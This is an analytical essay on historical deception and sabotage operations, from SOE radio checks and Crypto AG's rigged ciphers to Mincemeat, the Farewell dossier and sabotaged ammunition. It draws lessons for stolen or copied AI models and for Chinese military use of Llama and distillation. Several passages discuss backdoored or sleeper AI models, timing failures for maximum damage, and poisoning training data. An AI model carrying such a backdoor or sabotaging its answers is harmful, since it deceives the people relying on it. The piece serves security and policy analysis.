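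An example with invented numbers shows when this excuse is reasonable. Suppose the enemy controls one operator in ten, controlled operators always leave out the check, and free operators forget it in one message out of five. After one message without the check, the chance that the enemy controls the operator is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent, and an officer might reasonably wait for the next message. After three in a row, the 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, and the chance rises to about 93 percent. This calculation assumes that free operators forget at random. If some of them never include the check, a third missing check adds little evidence to the first, and an officer who thought Lauwers was that kind of operator could explain away any number of messages.

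SOE probably also had more to lose than MI6 by believing the warning. It planned to build up a resistance force in the Netherlands, and cutting off Lauwers meant starting again almost from nothing. SOE radioed one operator a reminder to use his check, which hinted to the Germans receiving the message that something was missing. Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, later said he had grown suspicious because every Dutch message could be deciphered, while agents in every other country sent some that could not. His memoir appeared in 1998, so hindsight may have shaped his account, but the reasoning is sound because people in hiding are more likely to make coding errors than staff at a desk.

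Each captured agent could bring another radio and code, which Giskes used to ask for more agents and supplies. By 1944 the Germans had captured more than 50 agents, most of whom they executed, and collected tons of weapons and explosives. Histories commonly put the RAF's losses on these flights at about a dozen aircraft. The Germans knew in advance where and when the planes would come, and could shoot them down on the way home, after the drop.

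In August 1943 two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison and reached Switzerland, where they told their story. Giskes used one of his radios to tell London that the Gestapo had recruited them, and the British locked both men up when they arrived in England. So London got no warning over the captured radios, and Giskes also used them to help discredit people who could warn it. He ended the operation on April 1, 1944, with a mocking message in plain text. SOE resumed work in the Netherlands that year under new leadership, but the British now distrusted the Dutch resistance and made little use of it.

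A captured system can carry a signal to its owner, but the signal works only if the owner heeds it. The secret passphrase that Banerjee describes produces a signal only when the AI model's maker asks for it. A mark that the maker's own serving software adds to each genuine answer would be closer to Lauwers's check, because answers from a copy running elsewhere would lack the mark. Someone would still have to see those answers and take the missing mark seriously. A company with millions of users would come across many unmarked answers with innocent causes, such as customers pasting the text into another document, and its staff might learn to disregard them, as SOE's did.

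Giskes could not verify the security check that Lauwers gave him. His only evidence that it was genuine was that London kept answering, but a more alert SOE could also have kept answering and used the radio to feed him false information. Similarly, a state that steals a model and hears nothing from its maker does not know whether the maker has missed the theft or is keeping quiet about it.

### How two intelligence services bought a cipher company

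The Germans had to capture SOE's radios one at a time. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had a more dependable arrangement because they owned the manufacturer, Crypto AG.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Its founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune in the Second World War from the M-209, a small hand-cranked machine. An American factory built 140,000 of them for the U.S. Army. In the early 1950s he developed the CX-52, which was much harder to break. American codebreakers feared they would lose access to most of the world's secret messages if he sold it freely. William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's, asked him to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved.

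The operation became public in 2020 through leaked CIA and BND histories. Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, dates the first secret agreement to a dinner in Washington in 1951. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a technical history based on the same documents, describes a looser arrangement in which American officials turned down Friedman's proposals, Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted, and nobody signed a contract until 1960.

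By the late 1960s Hagelin was in his seventies and ready to sell. French and West German intelligence wanted to buy the company together. The Germans brought in the CIA, which insisted on leaving out the French. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs, about $5.7 million at the time. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners' identities using shell companies and bearer shares, which carry no name and belong to whoever holds them. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role. The two agencies split the profits and spent them on other operations. Germany sold its half to the CIA in the early 1990s for about $17 million, and the CIA kept the company running until 2018.

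Crypto AG's customers included Iran, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Libya, Italy, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected its ties to the West. According to Crypto Museum, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was reading about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977. The agency estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 percent or less. The Daily Herald quotes Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, as saying he could answer about 85 percent of President Carter's questions about how Tehran was reacting. These numbers come from people who were proud of the operation, but the customers' complaints to the company support the general picture.

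### How the machines were weak

At first the company sold weaker models to countries that Washington had not approved. In the 1960s the NSA and CIA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different guidance on using the machines securely. Electronics then allowed the NSA to design the weakness into the cipher itself.

An electronic cipher machine produces a long stream of ones and zeros that looks random and adds it to the message bit by bit. The recipient's machine has the same key, so it can produce the same stream and remove it. The stream often comes from a shift register, a row of cells that each hold a one or a zero. At every step the bits move one place to the left, and the bit that drops off the end joins the stream. To fill the empty cell on the right, the machine adds up the bits that certain cells held before the move and writes a zero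 if the sum is even or a one if it is odd.

How soon the register repeats depends on which cells the designer chooses to add. A register with four cells that adds the first and second bits from the left goes through 15 steps before it repeats. If it adds the first and third instead, it repeats after six steps at most. Once the stream repeats, two stretches of text, A and B, are enciphered with the same bits, K. An eavesdropper can add the two enciphered stretches, and because K + K is always zero in this arithmetic, (A + K) + (B + K) leaves only A + B. A codebreaker can often separate the two texts without learning the key.

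Crypto AG's machines used longer registers in more complicated combinations, so customers could not spot the weakness at a glance. Peter Jenks of the NSA realized that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose output looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to break it. The NSA then designed the inner workings of the H-460, the company's first all-electronic model. Crypto Museum knows of only one device, a voice encryptor, that sent its secret key along with the message. The others were weaker than they looked. The NSA still had to intercept and break each message, but breaking it could take seconds where it might otherwise have taken months.

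The machines worked well for customers. Messages arrived intact, and eavesdroppers without the NSA's knowledge and computers usually could not read them. In the 1970s governments were eager to replace their old mechanical machines with electronic ones, which seemed superior but were easier for the Americans to break. A machine that serves its maker's interests can still perform well for its user, and better performance gives the user less reason to look for a replacement.

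### Suspicion without proof

Many of Crypto AG's engineers and customers found weaknesses in its machines. The engineers did not know who owned the company and often wondered why managers replaced their designs with worse ones from outside. Jürg Spörndli found he could break the HC-500 series, the company's flagship, by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original. Mengia Caflisch designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it could not break it. The factory built 50 machines with it before managers noticed, and the company sold those to banks. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired a weak machine for Syria. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. Among customers, Italy and Egypt found fault with the H-460 by 1976, and the Argentine navy discovered the flaw in the HC-500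 in 1979.

A customer who found a weakness still did not know whether it was deliberate. According to the BND's history, the CIA and BND required a rigged cipher to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and any flaw that was discovered to pass as a mistake. Statistical tests check, for example, whether ones and zeros are equally common and whether short patterns appear about as often as they would by chance. A cipher's output can pass such tests and still follow a rule that its designer can exploit.

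When customers complained, the company apologized and gave them a better cipher, which the NSA could also read. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the two agencies recruited in 1979, was especially good at this. He openly discussed the old ciphers' faults, told customers that those ciphers dated from before his time, and supplied a replacement that withstood the known attack. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina accused the company of having exposed its messages to the British. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Argentina's suspicion was right, though accounts differ on who helped the British. The Washington Post reports that the United States passed them intelligence from Argentine messages, while Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed them how to break the machines.

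Customers could trust the manufacturer to repair an accidental flaw but not a deliberate one, because a manufacturer that has sabotaged a product will use the repair to do it again. Argentina had the skill to find the first flaw, but then accepted a replacement from the people who had put it there.

Switzerland had a better chance than most states of finding out whether Crypto AG's machines had been weakened. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, describes how the company's former head of development told the federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad, but did not get one until 1982, from a neighboring country. A year later it concluded that it could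 neither prove nor conclusively refute the charge. The machine's circuits did not match the description in the user's manual, but the mismatch could have been due to either tampering or a bad manual. The office then turned to the machines Switzerland itself used, and had no staff left to help the police.

The police tried again in 1994. Iran had arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the rigging, and held him for nine months. When he returned, he publicly accused the company. The police questioned him and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers, but only two could describe any tampering. The police eventually gave up without establishing who owned the company. Yet Swiss foreign intelligence already had reliable information about the owners by the autumn of 1993, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020),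 which translates and supplements the committee's summary. This information settled a question that laboratory examination of the machine could not. The service went on to collect the technical details it needed to read the weak machines itself, and did not tell the responsible minister.

Examination worked better when the examiners had more information. The Swiss authorities could inspect the devices they bought from Crypto AG and influence their design, and the committee concluded that the company had never sold them a weak one. But another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold weakened machines to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and the government didn't find out until sometime between 2002 and 2008.

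Changing suppliers did not reliably solve the problem either. Egypt eventually turned to an Austrian firm, Mils Electronic, which Crypto Museum lists among the companies under Western control, though the extent of that control is unclear. Iran, which knew that Libya also used Crypto AG machines, had been uneasy since 1986, when President Reagan cited messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin as proof that Libya had bombed a Berlin nightclub. Iran nevertheless resumed its purchases almost immediately after releasing Bühler. Iraq escaped the problem by insisting on making its own equipment.

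These governments, unlike a captor, bought machines that the maker had prepared for them. A thief who stole a Crypto AG machine from a Swiss ministry would have got a sound one, much as the thief of a commercial AI model gets the version that paying customers use. The problem with repairs applies more directly to AI. A state that finds a fault in a downloaded model may be tempted to wait for the maker's next version, just as Argentina accepted its new cipher. Tests might show that the fault has gone without revealing what else the maker had changed.

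## Planted documents, flawed designs and sabotaged ammunition

The CIA and the BND could weaken whole lines of cipher machines because they owned the factory. A state that only expects its enemy to steal from it can plant something false among genuine items and let the enemy take it. Intelligence services have done this with letters on a corpse, turbines, a nuclear blueprint and rifle cartridges. Most of the victims, like a state that steals an AI model, believed they had something the owner wanted to keep from them, so they had less reason to suspect that the owner had prepared it for them.

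### Operation Mincemeat

By early 1943 the Allies had chosen Sicily as their next target after North Africa, a choice that was easy to guess from a map. To draw German troops elsewhere, the British intelligence officers Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley planned to float a corpse ashore in Spain with letters pointing to Greece and Sardinia as the next targets. Spain was officially neutral, but its officials shared what they found with the Abwehr. The British had learned this in September 1942, when one of their aircraft crashed off Cádiz and the Germans obtained a copy of a notebook carried by a French agent on board. The Germans dismissed the notebook as disinformation.

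For the new operation, Montagu and Cholmondeley used the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless man who had died after eating rat poison. They dressed him as Major William Martin, a Royal Marines officer carrying letters to commanders in North Africa. In the most important letter, Sir Archibald Nye, one of the British Army's most senior generals, wrote to General Harold Alexander about reinforcements for landings at two places in Greece and named Sicily as a cover target, which the Allies would only pretend to attack. In a second letter, Lord Louis Mountbatten introduced Martin to Admiral Andrew Cunningham as an expert on landing craft and made a clumsy joke about sardines, which the planners hoped would make the Germans think of Sardinia.

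A complete invasion plan would have looked too good to be true. As Zabecki explains in *The 'Man Who Never Was'* (2023), the planners preferred a private letter that referred to the plan indirectly, so that the Germans would have to work out the targets. Nye wrote it himself after other people's drafts had sounded unnatural, and he included remarks about medals and appointments. The Mountbatten letter, which SMU, a Texas university, has posted online, gives a reason for an officer to be carrying Nye's letter: it contained remarks that others in the War Office should not see, so it "could not go by signal". Mountbatten also hinted that the raid on Dieppe in 1942 had gone badly, which the British had not yet admitted. Zabecki thinks this made the letters more credible.

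The items in Martin's pockets supported the story. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* lists letters from his father and fiancée, theater ticket stubs, a receipt for an engagement ring and complaints from his tailor about late payment. The planners matched the dates so that anyone who laid out the papers could follow Martin's last days in London. A British submarine released the body near Huelva on April 30. The local vice-consul then discussed the missing briefcase with his embassy in a code the Germans had broken. He had to sound desperate to get it back, but SuperSummary's *Operation Mincemeat*, a guide to Ben Macintyre's history of the operation, notes that he could not push so hard that Spain returned it before the Germans had read the letters inside.

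### How German intelligence checked the letters

Spanish officials removed the letters from their sealed envelopes, and the Germans had the originals for only an hour, too little time for laboratory tests. After the Spanish resealed the envelopes, a senior Abwehr officer in Madrid inspected them, but this did not test whether the letters were true. He wanted to be sure the British would not notice that the letters had been removed, because they might then change their plans.

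Alexis von Roenne, the German army's chief intelligence analyst for the west, gave the first full assessment on May 11. According to an extract from Macintyre's book in Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026), he had only a secondhand account of the discovery from the Abwehr's Madrid station. A further report had not reached Berlin, and no German expert had examined the body. Von Roenne's analysts usually distrusted unconfirmed Abwehr reports, yet he called the circumstances and contents "absolutely convincing proof of the reliability of the letters".

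The Germans already had a reason to doubt the letters. According to SuperSummary, the Abwehr's report misdated the theater tickets, which implied that Martin had spent about three days in the water, while the Spanish doctors had estimated eight to ten. On the day of von Roenne's assessment, the German embassy in Madrid seemed to confirm the letters when it reported that, according to reliable Spanish sources, the Allies would soon attack Sardinia and Corsica. But Spanish officials had handled the letters, so this report may have been based on them.

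Several people in the chain wanted the letters to be real. Macintyre points out that the Abwehr's agent in Huelva had his reputation at stake, and that its officer in Madrid, who had Jewish ancestry, was safer if he could claim a great success. Macintyre also suggests that von Roenne hated Hitler and passed on the letters knowing they were false. That would explain von Roenne's lack of caution, but the Germans could have believed the letters even if he was loyal. German naval intelligence also accepted them within a day or so, though it may have relied on his judgment, and Hitler already feared an attack on the Balkans.

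The planners had also chosen a lie that German observation could not easily disprove. German aircraft were photographing landing craft in North African ports that week, but the craft could sail to Sardinia as easily as to Sicily. Nye's letter named Sicily as the cover target, which gave the Germans a reason to dismiss any real sign of an attack there as a deception. It also used Husky, the real code name for the invasion of Sicily, for the landings in Greece, so a German who later overheard the name would think of Greece.

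On May 12 Hitler ordered that Sardinia and the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, take precedence over everything else. He sent a panzer division from France to Greece. The Allies landed in Sicily instead, on July 9. Nobody can say how much the letters contributed. The historian Michael Howard considered Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war, but thought Hitler's obsession with the Balkans did more to shape the campaign. The British did know that the Germans had read the letters and believed them. An eyelash they had put in one letter was missing when the letters came back, the paper had extra folds, and on May 14 Bletchley Park deciphered a German message that repeated the false plan.

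Zabecki points out that if the Germans had recognized the letters as a plant, they could have taken them as evidence that the Allies were going to Sicily. A captor that finds a planted falsehood in an AI model could similarly infer which subject the maker thought worth protecting. But the captor could easily repeat von Roenne's mistake and accept a false answer because it is well written, consistent and close to what its officers already believe.

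### The Farewell dossier

The British had to guess what German intelligence would accept, but nearly forty years later the CIA had a list of what Soviet intelligence wanted. The KGB had set up Directorate T in 1970 to collect Western science and technology, and its officers abroad were known as Line X. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what they brought back, offered his services to France. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) mentions that Vetrov already knew a Frenchman named Prévost, who worked with French counterespionage and had once helped him hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials. French intelligence gave Vetrov the code name Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

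Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, read the 4,000 KGB documents that Vetrov supplied. They named more than 200 Line X officers, showed that Line X had met between two thirds and three quarters of its requirements, and listed what it still needed. In *Duping the Soviets*, his account for a CIA journal, Weiss recalls meeting William Casey, the agency's director, in January 1982 and proposing that the CIA supply the missing items itself. These versions would seem genuine on arrival and fail later, which in an AI model would be called sleeper behavior. A Soviet factory could then test a stolen part, find that it worked and install it.

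The CIA ran the operation with the FBI and the Defense Department. Its staff compared Vetrov's documents with applications for export licenses to find openings in the KGB's supply routes, and American companies helped prepare the goods. According to Weiss, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defense. An AI company that alters its answers to suspected copiers would be using a similar method, and the copiers' questions would show the company what they wanted.

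Weiss had proposed the operation, and he gives no technical details that an outsider could check. He writes that the Soviet Union never detected it, but that is hard to know from Washington. Even suspicious Soviet engineers might have struggled to detect the sabotage because, as Weiss says, Soviet industry had poor quality control. If a turbine failed, the sabotage would have looked like an ordinary breakdown, which makes the operation's results hard to establish.

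Weiss also told Casey that the plan would work even if a double agent betrayed it, because the Soviets, "being a suspicious lot", would then question everything Line X had collected, including the genuine material. The German dismissal of the French agent's notebook in 1942 shows that an intelligence service can reject real information in this way. But if the Soviets never discovered the sabotage, as Weiss maintains, this prediction was never tested. They did learn that Line X was in trouble, because Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources.

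### The claim about the Siberian pipeline

The best-known story about the Farewell dossier is that CIA software blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. It comes from *At the Abyss* (2004), a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who also served on Reagan's National Security Council. Reed wrote, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way*, that the software controlling the pumps, turbines and valves would "go haywire, after a decent interval". He claimed the result was the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported the claim shortly before the book appeared.

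Reed was in a position to hear about such an operation, and the newspaper columnist William Safire told much the same story in February 2004. His column, reprinted in Taipei Times (2004), credits Weiss with the explosion. Safire had known Weiss since they worked in the Nixon White House, so he might have heard the story from him. But the column came out only weeks before Reed's book, so it may not be independent confirmation.

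Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called the American account "rubbish". In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he confirmed an explosion but blamed poor construction. A KGB officer had reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service, but the evidence for the American account is thin. A forum discussion, *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982?*, traces the claim to Reed alone and quotes a book on cybercrime that says he relied on a single document.

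Weiss's account is also hard to reconcile with Reed's. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline, but neither software nor an explosion. Secrecy might explain the omission, although he was willing to mention sabotaged chips and factories. Reed's account also leaves little time for the operation. Weiss proposed his idea to Casey in January 1982. For the software to cause an explosion that year, the CIA would have had to write it and get the KGB to steal it, and Soviet engineers would have had to install it on a working pipeline, all within months. An accident on a badly built pipeline is more likely. The wider program of flawed goods is more credible, because Weiss took part in it and makes more modest claims.

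### Operation Merlin

A faulty blueprint can waste its recipient's time and money, as a faulty turbine does, but it also contains correct information that the recipient can keep. In February 2000 the CIA sent a Russian nuclear scientist to Vienna with plans for the device that triggers a nuclear bomb. According to the Foreign Policy Association, he was to give them to an Iranian official and offer further help for money. The CIA had hidden a flaw in the design, hoping that Iran would waste effort on a device that could not work.

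The scientist had moved to the United States in the 1990s. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Government calls three former and current CIA officers to testify* reports that the CIA had paid him around $300,000 over two years for what he knew about the Russian nuclear program. He testified under his code name, Merlin, at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking the operation to the journalist James Risen. He said he had trouble even finding the Iranians' address in Vienna, according to the Associated Press' *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*.

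Risen had told the story in his book *State of War* (2006). In a passage reproduced in emptywheel's *CIA Doesn't Want You to Know It Gave Iran Nuclear Blueprints* (2011), the Russian looks at the plans in a San Francisco hotel room and within minutes tells the CIA officers that something is wrong with them. Risen also wrote that the Russian later opened the envelope and added a letter warning the Iranians about the problem. This second claim is disputed. emptywheel's *Walter Pincus' Great Intelligence Work* (2015) quotes the journalist Walter Pincus, who found that the CIA's testimony and memos at the trial differed from Risen's account. The witnesses were defending their own operation, but they were under oath, and the memos were not written for the public.

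If the account of the hotel room scene is accurate, a trained reader could spot a problem almost at once. Iran's engineers might still have missed it, because they may not have had the Russian's experience of working on nuclear weapons. But the CIA could not know how good they were, or whom they might ask for help.

Iran also had blueprints from a Pakistani scientist to compare with the plans. Business Insider's *Here's The Story Of A Spectacular CIA Screw-Up* relays a warning from nuclear experts whom Risen consulted that Iran's engineers could use the comparison to identify the flaw and learn from the rest. A false design has to be almost entirely correct to be convincing. Where two designs from different sources agree, both are probably correct, so the engineers can concentrate on the differences. The agency took this risk, but there appears to be no public evidence that Iran built anything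 from the CIA's plans.

A state with AI models from two makers can compare their answers in the same way. The comparison helps only if the models' errors are independent. If both learned from the same false document, or if one is a distilled copy of the other, they may agree on the error, much as the Madrid embassy may have "confirmed" the letters by reporting what was in them.

Planted designs can also mislead the planter's allies. A critical Guernica article on the trial reports that Operation Merlin continued for years and that the CIA considered extending it beyond Iran. It also quotes a concern that a hostile intelligence agency could plant incriminating evidence in Iran for international nuclear inspectors to find. Inspectors who find a weapon design have to consider whether Iran drew it, bought it or received it from someone who wanted it found.

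### Exploding cartridges in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the Studies and Observations Group (SOG), a secret American unit, sent patrols behind enemy lines in Laos and Cambodia. The patrols often found enemy ammunition that they could neither carry away nor completely destroy. SOG's commander, Colonel John Singlaub, suggested leaving it in place and adding sabotaged rounds. The resulting program, Project Eldest Son, ran from 1967 to 1969. Most public knowledge of it comes from declassified reports and from veterans such as John Plaster, who later wrote about the unit.

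Technicians took apart cartridges for the AK-47, the standard rifle of the North Vietnamese army, and replaced the gunpowder with a high explosive that looked similar. When a soldier fired one of these cartridges, the pressure rose to more than five times the normal level and burst the rifle in front of his face. The technicians also sabotaged machine-gun cartridges and prepared mortar shells that exploded inside the tube. Patrols usually put a single bad cartridge in a magazine or a case, so an investigator who examined the remaining cartridges after an accident would find nothing wrong with them.

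SOG wanted soldiers to blame their supplier, so it forged documents in which communist officials acknowledged the exploding weapons, played down the danger and mentioned quality problems at Chinese factories. Like Nye's letter, the forgeries left readers to draw the intended conclusion themselves. A soldier who read a clumsy official reassurance might conclude that the accidents were common and that his commanders were hiding them. He might then distrust his rifle, his officers and China, which supplied much of the ammunition.

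The sabotaged ammunition could also kill Americans. Some SOG men carried AK-47s so that the enemy would mistake them for its own troops, and ordinary American soldiers sometimes fired captured rifles. SOG could tell its own men to use only ammunition from a source it trusted, but it could not explain the danger to half a million other troops without giving the secret away. The military instead warned them that enemy weapons and ammunition were badly made and might explode. These warnings protected American soldiers and also supported the forged documents, because the enemy could hear them too.

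American patrols found burst rifles, but there is no reliable public count of the casualties. The American press reported details of the program in 1969, and it ended that year. Nobody could recall the cartridges still in circulation. An AI maker that spreads false training material for a rival to collect would face the same problem, because its own staff might later gather the material from the internet and train on it.

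### The arithmetic of doubt

A simple calculation shows how much sabotage it takes to make captured goods useless. Suppose a soldier gains G whenever he fires a good cartridge and loses L whenever he fires a sabotaged one. If sabotaged cartridges make up a share p of his supply, his average result per shot is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is positive only while p is below G/(G + L). If a burst rifle does 99 times as much harm as a good shot does good, L is 99G and the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. At that rate, 100 rounds gain 99G from the good shots and lose 99G from the bad one. At 2 percent, they gain 98G and lose 198G, so the soldier would do better to throw the ammunition away even though 98 percent of it is sound.

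The calculation assumes that the same share applies to every cartridge and that the soldier cannot tell good ones from bad. It also assumes that G and L stay the same from shot to shot, and that he cares only about the average.

Sabotaged cartridges from Eldest Son almost certainly made up far less than 1 percent of the North Vietnamese army's supply. According to declassified reports, SOG had placed 3,638 sabotaged rifle cartridges by the middle of 1969. That would be 1 percent of a stock of about 364,000, and the army had many times more than that. If its soldiers had known the true share, they should have kept shooting. The forged documents mattered because soldiers act on the share they believe in. A soldier persuaded by rumors that it was 2 percent would discard good ammunition.

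The share of bad cartridges also varied with where the ammunition came from. One bad cartridge in a magazine of 30 is 3.3 percent, well above the threshold, while one in a crate of 1,400 is about 0.07 percent. A soldier who knew this would refuse a magazine found on a trail and accept a crate from a guarded depot. For AI models, the equivalent is how the captor obtained the weights. A model in a crashed drone resembles the magazine on the trail, because its maker expected to lose it.

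Inspection also changes the result. Suppose 5 percent of a batch is bad and a test removes nine out of ten bad items without rejecting any good ones. Of every 1,000 items, 950 good ones and five bad ones remain, so the bad share falls to about 0.5 percent and the batch is worth using again. SOG made such testing difficult because its cartridges looked normal, so anyone who wanted to be certain had to take them apart. A test that removes only one bad item in ten makes little difference, because 45 bad items remain among 995, or 4.5 percent.

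Inspection can't separate good copies of an AI model from bad ones, because the copies are identical, and if one is sabotaged, they all are. For a model, p is the captor's estimate of how often sabotage will spoil an answer, and G and L depend on the task. If the model translates newspapers and the loss from a bad translation is four times the gain from a good one, the threshold is 20 percent. If it selects targets and the loss from a bad answer is 999 times the gain from a good one, the threshold is 0.1 percent. A state could reasonably use the same model to translate newspapers and refuse to use it to select targets.

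An average failure rate can mislead the captor if the maker controls when the model fails. A sabotaged cartridge goes off whenever somebody fires it, but the maker of a backdoored model can wait until a failure would do the most damage. A rate of one bad answer in 10,000 is well below the 1 percent threshold, but it is too high if the maker can save the bad answer for a decision where the loss is 20,000 times the usual gain. The threshold for that loss is about one in 20,000.

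The maker could also follow SOG's example and raise the captor's estimate of the risk of sabotage without sabotaging anything, by spreading a rumor that stolen copies of its model contain a backdoor. A captor that wanted to use the model for sensitive work would then have to test it at length or give it up. But the maker's customers would hear the rumor too, and they could not easily show that their own copies were clean.

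## American AI models in Chinese military research

The best public evidence of a military using a rival's AI models comes from Chinese journals and patent applications. Researchers at Chinese military institutions have adapted Meta's open-weight Llama models and trained small models on the answers of American chatbots, a method called distillation. No public evidence shows that any of them used stolen weights. Downloading and distillation still carry some of the same hazards as theft, but they differ in how much the American company could see and change.

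### ChatBIT, a military model built on Llama

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described a model called ChatBIT in a defense journal. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University and two at the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that existing language models made up too much to be reliable for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material. They therefore fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Meta released LLaMA-13B in early 2023, but Reuters identified ChatBIT's base as the later Llama 2 13B.

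The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU and between 1.59 and 3.21 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words or phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are poor at catching false facts. If a model reproduces a 20-word reference answer but gets one word wrong, such as a missile's range, it still matches 95 percent of the words. One such mistake in 100 otherwise perfect answers would lower the model's average score by only 0.05 points.

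The researchers also gave examples, which Cheung (2024) summarizes in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Cheung's account shows that this figure was a claim about Vicuna, and that nobody had measured ChatBIT against GPT-4.

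ChatBIT's developers hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether the PLA had put it into service. Meta's response appears in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a reprint of the Reuters story. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, said any use by the PLA was unauthorized. A Meta spokesperson called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" compared with China's own spending on AI. Llama's terms prohibited military use and espionage, but Meta had few ways to enforce them once the weights were public.

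Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that 100,000 records could achieve much when most models train on trillions of tokens, or pieces of text. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training from scratch. But she had reason to doubt the results, because ChatBIT's small gains in word overlap over one older chatbot do not show that a commander could rely on it.

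### What a Llama model brings with it

Meta had no log of ChatBIT's use, and the project became public only because its developers published a paper. Meta could have put a backdoor in Llama only before releasing the model to everyone, so one aimed at the PLA was unlikely. ChatBIT's training would probably not have removed such a backdoor.

Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in discussing a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, so the developers probably used it. In an ordinary layer of a model, the computer multiplies the input x by a large table of weights, W, to get Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds two much thinner tables, A and B, so that the layer produces

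Wx + BAx.

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. If A has 8 rows and 5,000 columns, and B has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, together they contain only 80,000 weights, and training changes only those. The original weights stay the same, including any that make the model respond to a trigger. Adding A and B could still disrupt a backdoor, but probably only by chance.

Ordinary faults were a more realistic problem. Chinese researchers complained that Llama's training text was too general for military work and included too little Chinese. The 100,000 records may have filled some of these gaps, but they came from the internet, so anyone who could guess where the developers would look could have planted false information there.

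One of ChatBIT's developers belonged to the Academy's Military Science Information Research Center. Researchers at the center had already warned in November 2023 that rival countries could use AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese intelligence, according to *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future (Haver, 2025). They also listed "algorithmic black boxes" among the technology's reliability problems and recommended tools for tracing and verifying what AI systems produce. The abstract of the ChatBIT paper nevertheless mentions only tests of answer quality.

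Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, ran a more informative test of Llama 2. In a simulated air battle, they used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made quick adjustments. Cheung reports that adding Llama raised the simulation's score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Consistently bad settings would have lowered the score, but as with the Hornet drone, a simulation might not include a backdoor's trigger.

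### The review of more than 80 papers and patents

At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation and related work. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analyzed over 60 of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more. In the Reuters account, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Cheung argues that military-linked researchers want the reasoning steps of Western models as well as their answers, because reasoning is expensive to develop and a small model can learn to imitate it.

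The total of 80 overstates how many military projects copied American models. Some of the papers, for example, describe shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone, which is a common use of distillation and doesn't require an American original. Cheung (2026) notes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that most of the work on public security seems to have copied Chinese models. Patent applications are even weaker evidence. Haver found one from the Academy of Military Sciences that refers to ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, but also to Gopher and Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind never released, so the applicants may have just been listing well-known models.

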